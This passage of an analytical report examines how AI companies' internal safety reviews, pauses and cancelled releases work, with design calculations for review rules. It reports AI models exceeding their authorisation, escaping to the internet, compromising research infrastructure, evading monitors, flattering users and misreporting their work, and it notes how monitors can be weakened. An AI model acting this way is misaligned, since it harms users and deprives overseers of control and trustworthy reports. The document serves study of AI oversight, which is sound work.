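A company can also apply the stronger safeguards without deciding whether a model has reached the capability threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not clearly rule out the relevant risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for this model, although it had done so for every earlier one. It did rule out that risk for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day without the extra protections.

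It applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combine the filters against weapons requests with security measures meant to stop criminals and other non-government attackers from stealing the model's weights.

Precautionary classification lets the launch go ahead and gives safety staff their protections without making them prove that the model is dangerous. Lawyers can describe the decision as a precaution, which concedes less than a finding of danger would.

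Well before it built Opus 4, which became the difficult case, Anthropic had placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted lighter safeguards. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it committed to showing that its models lacked certain dangerous abilities or, if it couldn't, to acting as if they had them. The policy in force in May 2025 also required Anthropic to test whether a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold.

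This kind of settlement weakens if a company accepts the label but leaves out some of the safeguards. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. A company can also make the safeguards easier to satisfy. Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

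Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. The argument is plausible for that particular danger, but Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that protecting the weights from sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. So whatever the motive, the change removed a requirement that Anthropic would have struggled to meet.

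### Extra monitoring and temporary exceptions

A company that doesn't want to restrict access to a model may agree to monitor its use more closely. Product managers then get a wide release, and safety staff get evidence of how people actually use the model. Lawyers tend to have mixed feelings about monitoring, because the records could show either that the company acted responsibly or that it saw a problem and did nothing.

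Monitoring gets weaker when it produces more alerts than staff can read. Suppose customers have two million conversations a day and a monitor flags one in a thousand. That makes 2,000 alerts a day, but the company has only ten reviewers, who can each check 30. The easy fix is to make the monitor less sensitive, so that it produces only 300 alerts. The company can still truthfully report that it monitors every conversation and that staff check every alert, even though the monitor no longer flags 85% of the conversations it used to flag.

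A time-limited exception lets a team proceed for a stated period without meeting a requirement. If the imagined company's new logging system were two weeks late, reviewers might allow the launch if staff checked the restricted accounts by hand until it was ready. The product team would keep its launch date, the safety staff would get a written acknowledgment that the requirement still applies, and the lawyers would get a record with an end date.

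The limits on an exception mostly weaken when it is renewed. A team with a two-week exception can cite two weeks without an incident as a reason for two more, much as NASA's engineers came to treat earlier flights with damaged seals as reassurance. A company can resist this by having someone more senior approve each extension and by requiring new evidence beyond the lack of reported incidents.

### Rewriting the rule

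A company may change a rule that repeatedly causes the same trouble. Anthropic's first policy required new tests of its most capable model every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic said the delay had given its teams time to draw out the model's abilities more fully. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequency over quality.

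The company missed a deadline by three days and responded by doubling the time allowed, from three months to six. The breach was trivial and better tests are worth having, but users can find many new ways to draw out a model's abilities in six months. This kind of change can suit both the researchers who want better tests and the managers who want fewer interruptions, so nobody inside the company has much reason to object.

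The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy was a far larger compromise over the rule itself. Anthropic had promised to pause training or deployment if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. But according to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

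In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group. It had expected to need protection against government-backed hackers stealing the weights of more dangerous models, but it made this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

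Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, and it must delay until it can do the same. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Karnofsky thinks this is roughly the situation today, because he believes some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

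The main argument for the change is that the old rule discouraged honest findings, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky felt this pressure over ASL-4.

A decision that month showed how awkward the old thresholds had become. Under one of them, Anthropic had to make a formal argument that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It also published a sabotage report on the model, as it had promised at an earlier launch, and so did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later the rewrite removed that threshold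 and kept only a higher one.

Karnofsky defends the rewrite on broader grounds. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and says he wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He says he never meant them to make one company pause by itself, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for many people thinking it had made a firmer promise.

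He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone at that point would seem to be raising a false alarm. In his view, rules motivate staff best when the target is ambitious but achievable. For example, he says he would run five kilometres faster by trying to beat his personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

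Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company may change, follows this idea. One goal was to build an internal method that could match all the participants in its public reward programme combined at finding jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. This useful result supports Karnofsky's point about achievable targets, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

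Critics can reply that a commitment matters only when it becomes hard to keep. If a company can rewrite its promise as that point approaches, outsiders learn little from the promise about what the company will do. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments for this reason. The two GovAI writers expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others because they had already doubted that it would pause, and they eventually took a fairly positive view of the new policy. They preferred an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, or to an exit clause that rewarded it for arguing that it contributed little to the danger.

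Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to one launch. The policy kept changing afterwards, with four revisions by July. Some revisions made it stricter, such as one that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review, while others gave the company more room. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it, and by July it had written that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

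Anthropic later used that freedom. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model, planned for November, by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard first. According to thezvi, Amodei also answered Calvin's criticism of the company by listing costly decisions it had made, including delaying Mythos and filtering very strictly for biological risks.

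These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. They don't replace the old commitment, because an executive who chooses a delay can also end it. The objection is therefore largely right about stopping, but it is less persuasive about disclosure, since Anthropic now has to publish regular assessments of its models and explain why it is going ahead.

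The new policy should at least make it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Techkoll, citing the Financial Times, reported that part of the policy was activated in November 2026. That would fit the prediction, but a single second-hand report that doesn't identify which part is weak evidence. The admission also has less effect than it once would have, because it no longer obliges the company to stop.

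GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made firmer promises without risking the company's survival, such as guaranteeing minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Such promises would not stop a dangerous race, but a company could keep them even when it most wanted to break them.

### A conditional approval in full

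The same problem arises when a company approves a single launch. Teams can all agree to vague wording because each can read it differently. Suppose the imagined company writes, "Approved for launch with appropriate cyber safeguards. The team will continue testing and monitor closely." The product managers take this as permission to launch, while the safety staff think the hacking tools will stay restricted until the repaired test is finished. Three months later, the tools are available to thousands of customers and nobody has rerun the test, but nobody has clearly broken the agreement.

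A full version would settle those points before the launch, which in this example takes place on 14 June.

| Part | Vague approval | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Launch" | The public gets this version of the model with hacking help blocked. Up to 50 named security firms, with no more than 10 users each, get the hacking tools on the company's own servers. Any new model version, new tool or release of the weights needs a new approval. |
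| Owner | "The team" | The head of product, by name, is responsible for meeting every condition. The chief executive signs the risk acceptance. |
| Evidence due | "Continue testing" | By 24 June, the testers send the reviewers the full logs of 100 break-in attempts on the repaired network, and the results of 20 applications for access under false names. |
| Expiry date | None | On 14 July the hacking tools switch off automatically, unless the chief executive and the head of safety sign a new approval based on that evidence. |
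| Stopping condition | None | The security engineer on duty switches off the tools within an hour if an unlisted user gets hacking help, a listed firm attacks a system without permission, the monitor fails for more than 30 minutes, or the model succeeds in more than 20 of the 100 attempts. |

The product managers know their launch date, 14 June, and what could interrupt the tools afterwards. The lawyers can compare the system card with a specific list of safeguards. The safety staff don't have to win the argument again in July, because the tools turn off unless somebody makes a case for keeping them on. The rest of the product stays available, so the company can enforce the expiry date without withdrawing the whole product.

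The limit of 20 successes in 100 attempts is appropriate if the company designed its monitoring for a model that breaks in on at most 20% of its attempts. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of a false alarm is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 30%, the model will exceed the limit about 98% of the time. A test with only 20 attempts and a limit of four successes would miss a model with that 30% rate nearly one time in four. The approval should therefore state the number of attempts as well as the limit.

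The engineer on duty needs the authority to switch off the tools without asking the head of product, who may have a sales target to meet. Turning them back on should require approval from both the chief executive and the head of safety. They should also have to approve any change to the conditions and record their reasons. Otherwise, if the model succeeds in 23 attempts, someone may claim afterwards that the limit was always meant to be 25.

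## Does internal review change what companies release?

Most launches go ahead, so outsiders can learn more about reviewers' power from unusual cases, in which a company stops, delays or withdraws a model, or launches it despite a warning or without asking for a review. Five questions help in every such case: what the reviewers knew, what they recommended, who decided, what changed, and who is the source of this information. Public accounts rarely cover all five. Companies often describe a fault and their response to it, but they seldom disclose what the reviewers advised.

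### OpenAI takes a model away from its own staff

In 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped its own staff from using a model built for long tasks, after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one was more likely to keep trying. Once, staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it published them on a public website.

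Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards switched on. OpenAI wrote, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. In one of those cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing sessions for no good reason, which a different reviewer might have rated as more severe.

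The pause changed internal use. But OpenAI is the only source for it, and published its account several weeks after restoring access. The company wrote that "we" paused the model, so it is unclear whether reviewers asked for the pause and who agreed to it.

### The summer training pauses

On 20 July, the day that account appeared, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This discovery also revealed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume.

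OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time. That run restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

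OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), though it said the attack had added urgency. Its earlier promise to halt development at the Critical level may also have played a part. But an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dates the pause to July, and OpenAI announced only on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Unless staff already had those test results in July, the attack must have prompted the pause.

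OpenAI wrote in its August notice that preliminary evaluations had also been enough to bring in stricter controls for Astra, which had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face. Work that didn't meet these controls had to stop. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research first in the queue.

The most lasting change may be the rule that staff should pause a job unless they can rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. Anyone who wants to keep the job running therefore has to show that it is safe, and staff can pause it at any hour without first persuading an executive. OpenAI has given no figures for how often staff have paused a job under the rule.

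OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If those models used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6%. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work.

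Customers saw much less disruption. OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, 27 days after the warning about the model's abilities, with its strongest hacking help restricted. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the release, but outsiders can't measure the delay without knowing the original date.

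OpenAI's tests show some change in the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations where the model couldn't solve its task, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so at least part of the improvement would probably have come without a pause.

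Anthropic paused some training that summer too. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Yet in mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both statements could be true if the paused environments were a small part of its training, but an outsider who heard only the mid-August statement would not have guessed that Anthropic had paused anything or was about to.

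### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended both the training of its most capable models and their use inside the company. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI later said it had lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September.

The public learned of the pause on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported the two announcements together, so readers would naturally have assumed that the government incidents caused the pause. OpenAI later attributed it to the September escape. The difference matters for judging the review process, because stopping work on the day of an escape is a much faster response than stopping it weeks or months after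 an incident.

OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort.

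OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

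OpenAI's frontier training has been running again since 1 October. The company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. Outsiders still rely mainly on the company's own statements that the repairs worked.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case in which test results stopped a planned launch. OpenAI had intended to release the model in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

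Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026). The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on telling users what work it had done. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, adds that the model sometimes began tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also better at writing and at long tasks, so OpenAI gave up an improvement to its product.

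The public knows more about this decision than about the training pauses, because a named safety executive gave reasons for it. But OpenAI published neither the model's scores nor the level it had to reach. Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That suggests somebody weighed the model's faults against its benefits, but nobody has said whether the safety staff asked for the cancellation or the executives proposed it.

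On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date". The institute had switched off some of OpenAI's protections, and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so customers may never see such behaviour. Still, a model can do well on its developer's tests and badly on someone else's. A review can block a release only over faults it finds, and one difference between GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor may be that OpenAI's tests could detect the newer model's faults.

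In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought OpenAI deserved credit but should not have been the one to decide. He argued that a company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and that its competitors might not be as careful. His objection would apply even if OpenAI's reviewers had done everything right.

### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India

The best-known overrides and bypasses are older, and most became public against the company's wishes. In late 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major deployments of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing with users in India before the board had approved it.

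Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had included GPT-4 without the board's approval.

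OpenAI's directors were also slow to find out. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting.

Because Microsoft bypassed the review, the reviewers had no chance to make recommendations, which might have been useful. Microsoft launched the new Bing widely in February 2023, and the chatbot soon sent threats to some users and a declaration of love to another. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations, a simple measure it could have tested in India.

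### The risk assessment of Google's Bard

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 in answer to ChatGPT. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, altered their risk assessment by removing the recommendation against launching and playing down the severity of the risks.

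Gennai disputed this. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also told Bloomberg (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023) that she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in research, product and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

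In both accounts, Gennai edited the document before the leaders saw it. If the newspaper's sources are right, the leaders may not have known that they were overriding anyone. If Gennai is right, the leaders saw a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written, and the reviewers had answered a question that was not theirs to answer. Comparing the two versions of the document would probably settle much of this, but Google hasn't published them. The review may also have affected the launch, since Google opened Bard through a waiting list in two countries and labelled it an experiment.

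### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and started to withdraw the update three days later.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's decision to release the update comes from the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable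 test results. It released the update, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

An imaginary A/B test with 10,000 users in each group shows why the numbers were so persuasive. Suppose 60% of users approve of the old version's answers and 62% approve of the new one's. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

The A/B test measures whether people like the answers, and people tend to like flattery. Its two-point gain is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the concerns of five uneasy testers, even though the gain is nearly three standard errors and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Running the test on a million users would have measured the same preference more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake.

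The testers apparently didn't recommend against the launch, so OpenAI didn't clearly override them. Its process had no way to treat experts' vague doubts as a reason to wait. The company then changed its launch rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as possible reasons to block one. It promised to block launches over these problems even when the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned more hands-on testing, new tests for sycophancy, and an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

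The 2025 rules were meant to catch models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at its work but less honest about it. OpenAI did not cite the rules when it publicly explained the cancellation, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that they played a part.

### What the eight cases have in common

| Case | What reviewers knew | What they recommended | Who decided | What changed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
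| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Misbehaviour that earlier tests had missed | Not public | OpenAI, nobody named | Staff lost access, then regained it with limits | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and, at some point, Astra's test results | Not public | OpenAI, nobody named | Some training stopped for two weeks or more; monitoring expanded | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's summer pause, 2026 | Breaches of three organisations | Not public | Anthropic, nobody named | Riskier training environments stopped for several weeks | Anthropic |
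| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | A research model had reached the internet | Not public | OpenAI, nobody named | Training and internal use stopped for 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions in tests | Not public, though the head of safety systems said it missed the bar | OpenAI, nobody named | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI and the Wall Street Journal |
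| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Nothing until the test was under way | Nothing | Microsoft | Nothing before the wider launch | A former OpenAI employee, then Microsoft |
| Bard, 2023 | Inaccurate and dangerous answers | Not to launch | Senior Google leaders | Google launched it as a limited experiment | Anonymous sources; Gennai disputes their account |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model felt slightly off | Nothing formal | OpenAI, nobody named | Withdrawal after three days, then new launch rules | OpenAI |

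The table includes only one formal recommendation against a launch, which was about Bard, and Google launched Bard anyway. Where a company did stop, outsiders can see that someone inside took the danger seriously, but they can't tell whether the reviewers persuaded an executive or an executive acted first. OpenAI's accounts of its three 2026 pauses, for example, don't mention its Safety Advisory Group.

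### Incidents, tests and timing

Every pause in training or internal use in the table came after something had gone wrong, which fits David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI. But review can also constrain companies without an incident, since tests led to the stricter controls on Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1.

In an earlier example, from July 2025, Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, though no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI released the model in August, after staff trained a version to be dangerous and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even that version stayed below the High threshold.

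The difference probably comes from when companies looked for problems. They tested models before a set release date, but training had fewer fixed checks. Before July 2026 OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and it did not monitor every job that gave tools to a model. A fault in an unmonitored job could go unnoticed until it caused an incident. If the new monitoring and the safety cases for training work, more pauses should follow a warning rather than an incident. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run may be an early example, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

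The timing of the cancelled release complicates this explanation. By late September, OpenAI had suffered a major security failure and several smaller ones, and Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace. A year earlier, the company might have released a model with the same test results. Its decision about GPT-4o suggests this, though the warning in that case was much vaguer.

### Stopping a release without stopping internal use

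A company can keep using a model after cancelling its release. OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further with reinforcement learning and build other GPT-6 models from it, while researchers studied what had caused its faults. According to InfoCity, the September training pause didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra. No public account establishes whether employees kept using the cancelled version for everyday work.

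Researchers have good reason to keep such a model, because they can't find out why it deceives people if they delete it. But the faults that led OpenAI not to release it could do more damage inside the company, where a model may have access to source code and to the systems that train its successors. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe whether or not a model stays inside the company. Jain described an "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users, but didn't describe the bar for internal use.

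At OpenAI, stopping internal use of a model has largely been separate from stopping a release. The company withdrew the long-horizon model from staff without announcing any change to a release, and in September it halted internal use of its most capable models while customers could still use theirs. A report that a company has "stopped" a model is therefore incomplete without details of who can still run it and with what access.

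### Why some stops cost more than others

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson pointed out that the news broke a day before the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers missed an upgrade but still had a very capable product. OpenAI also kept the base model, which preserved much of its investment. A company with nothing else to sell, or one that had to discard the whole model, would have found the decision much harder.

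Google was closer to that position in early 2023. ChatGPT had drawn a huge audience, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, and Google had no public rival to either. Two reviewers who wanted to hold back Bard were asking the company to go without a product its leaders thought it urgently needed.

Pausing can also do a company more harm when a rival keeps going. OpenAI announced its summer pause days after Anthropic had said that it didn't need to slow down. According to Axios, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the disagreement could have put them on different release schedules. A planned share sale can also encourage caution. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to worries about the safety of AI models, and another scandal could hurt a company that is about to go public.

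Another week of testing would have cost OpenAI little because customers already had a working version of GPT-4o, so cost doesn't explain the decision to release the update. The launch may have seemed safer than it was because the update was easy to reverse. OpenAI could withdraw it within about a day, although it couldn't undo the advice people had already received. It could not have withdrawn the model whose weights it planned to publish, and it delayed that release twice.

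### The cases nobody hears about

Known cases are a poor sample of what happens inside companies. Suppose a reviewer in the imagined company had asked in March for a stricter identity check, and the product team had added it that afternoon. Review would have changed the release, but nobody outside the company would have heard about it. They also wouldn't have heard if the chief executive had overruled the reviewer and no criminal had signed up, and the executive might then feel freer to overrule a reviewer again.

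The overrides and bypasses that become public are usually ones that caused trouble or upset an employee. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, so OpenAI had to explain it. People who knew about the Bard review spoke to reporters anonymously. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose a fortune in shares. That refusal is partly why he could talk about India. Former employees may be even more careful since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

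Companies choose which of their successes to publicise, and a well-timed pause can make a company look responsible and its technology look powerful. Jackson didn't believe the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a publicity stunt, though he expected some people to dismiss it as one. His reasons were that many people who work on AI sincerely fear it and that investors seemed to dislike the talk of danger. A newspaper broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which also counts against the theory.

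With two filters at work, the cases that outsiders can see don't reveal how often reviewers win. Let *w* be the share of disputes that reviewers win, *a* the chance that a win becomes public, and *b* the chance that a defeat does. The share of wins among the cases that outsiders hear about is then, on average,

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

Two companies can have the same public record even if reviewers are far more powerful at one of them. If each has 100 disputes, reviewers might win 90 at the first company and 40 at the second. The first company announces three of the 90 wins, and three of its ten defeats leak. At the second, three of the 40 wins become public and three of the 60 defeats leak, perhaps because its staff are more afraid to leak. Outsiders see three wins and three defeats at each company. To tell the two apart, they would need to know what share of wins and what share of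 defeats become public, and both depend on things that companies keep private.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. The public heard of many more stops in 2026 than in earlier years. Reviewers may have gained power, but some of the increase may also be due to companies disclosing more. That year, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing worrying behaviour by its models, and California's reporting law came into force.

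## How can a review process be designed to hold under pressure?

Teams can agree on fair rules for safety review most easily before anyone knows which launch the rules will delay. Once customers know the launch date, every rule about evidence or authority helps one team and hurts another. For its review to hold up under this pressure, a company has to decide in advance when review starts, what happens if nobody reaches a decision, and how much power reviewers have. It also has to settle whom reviewers report to, who controls their budget and data, how dissent reaches the directors, and how to record an override.

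### When review starts and what happens by default

Reviewers who first see a system three weeks before launch can do little except approve, restrict or delay it. If they join at the start of the project, they can choose the tests and warning levels before anyone has seen a result. The imagined company could then have agreed months earlier whether a break-in through a misconfigured server counts.

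Review also has to cover more than the launch. In January 2025 METR argued that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not enough. OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. It wrote in 2023 that the board approved deployments of models above a certain capability, but did not consider earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a given scale. A board limited to deployment decisions would not have examined the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

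Early review wastes some effort on projects that the company later abandons. To limit this, reviewers could hold a short first meeting to agree on the tests, then do a full review only before a large training run, internal use or release.

If the deadline arrives without a decision, the default rule decides the outcome. Suppose silence means approval after two weeks. In the earlier queue example, a team that could finish 10 reviews a month received 9.5, and the average case took two months. Under that model, the share of cases still unfinished after half a month is

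e^(−0.5/2) ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

If projects could launch without a decision from reviewers, the company would launch more than three-quarters of them before the review was finished. Requiring a decision before every launch lets a reviewer block a project by not answering.

A better default is to release the most restricted version the reviewers have already accepted, while a named executive settles the remaining disagreements within a few days. The imagined company would launch on time with the hacking help switched off. If it planned to publish the model's weights, it would have no restricted version to fall back on, so it would have to wait by default.

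### Should reviewers advise or veto?

Suppose five reviewers examine each system independently. Each misses a real danger 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe system 5% of the time. If any one of them can block a system, a dangerous one passes only when all five miss the danger:

0.3^5 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

But a safe system goes ahead only when all five accept it, so the reviewers block 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23% of safe systems. If three must object, a dangerous system passes whenever no more than two of them notice the danger:

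0.3^5 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 + 10 × 0.7^2 × 0.3^3 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

Under that rule, they block only about 0.1% of safe systems. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reviewers also share a blind spot.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems blocked | Dangerous systems that pass with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 23% | 20% |
| Two | 3% | 2% | 20% |
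| Three | 16% | 0.1% | 21% |

The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous. Requiring two objections to block a system, instead of three, blocks between six and seven more dangerous systems and about 20 more safe ones. Lowering the requirement from two objections to one blocks only one or two more dangerous systems and another 193 safe ones. This second change is worthwhile if letting a dangerous system through does more than about 136 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one.

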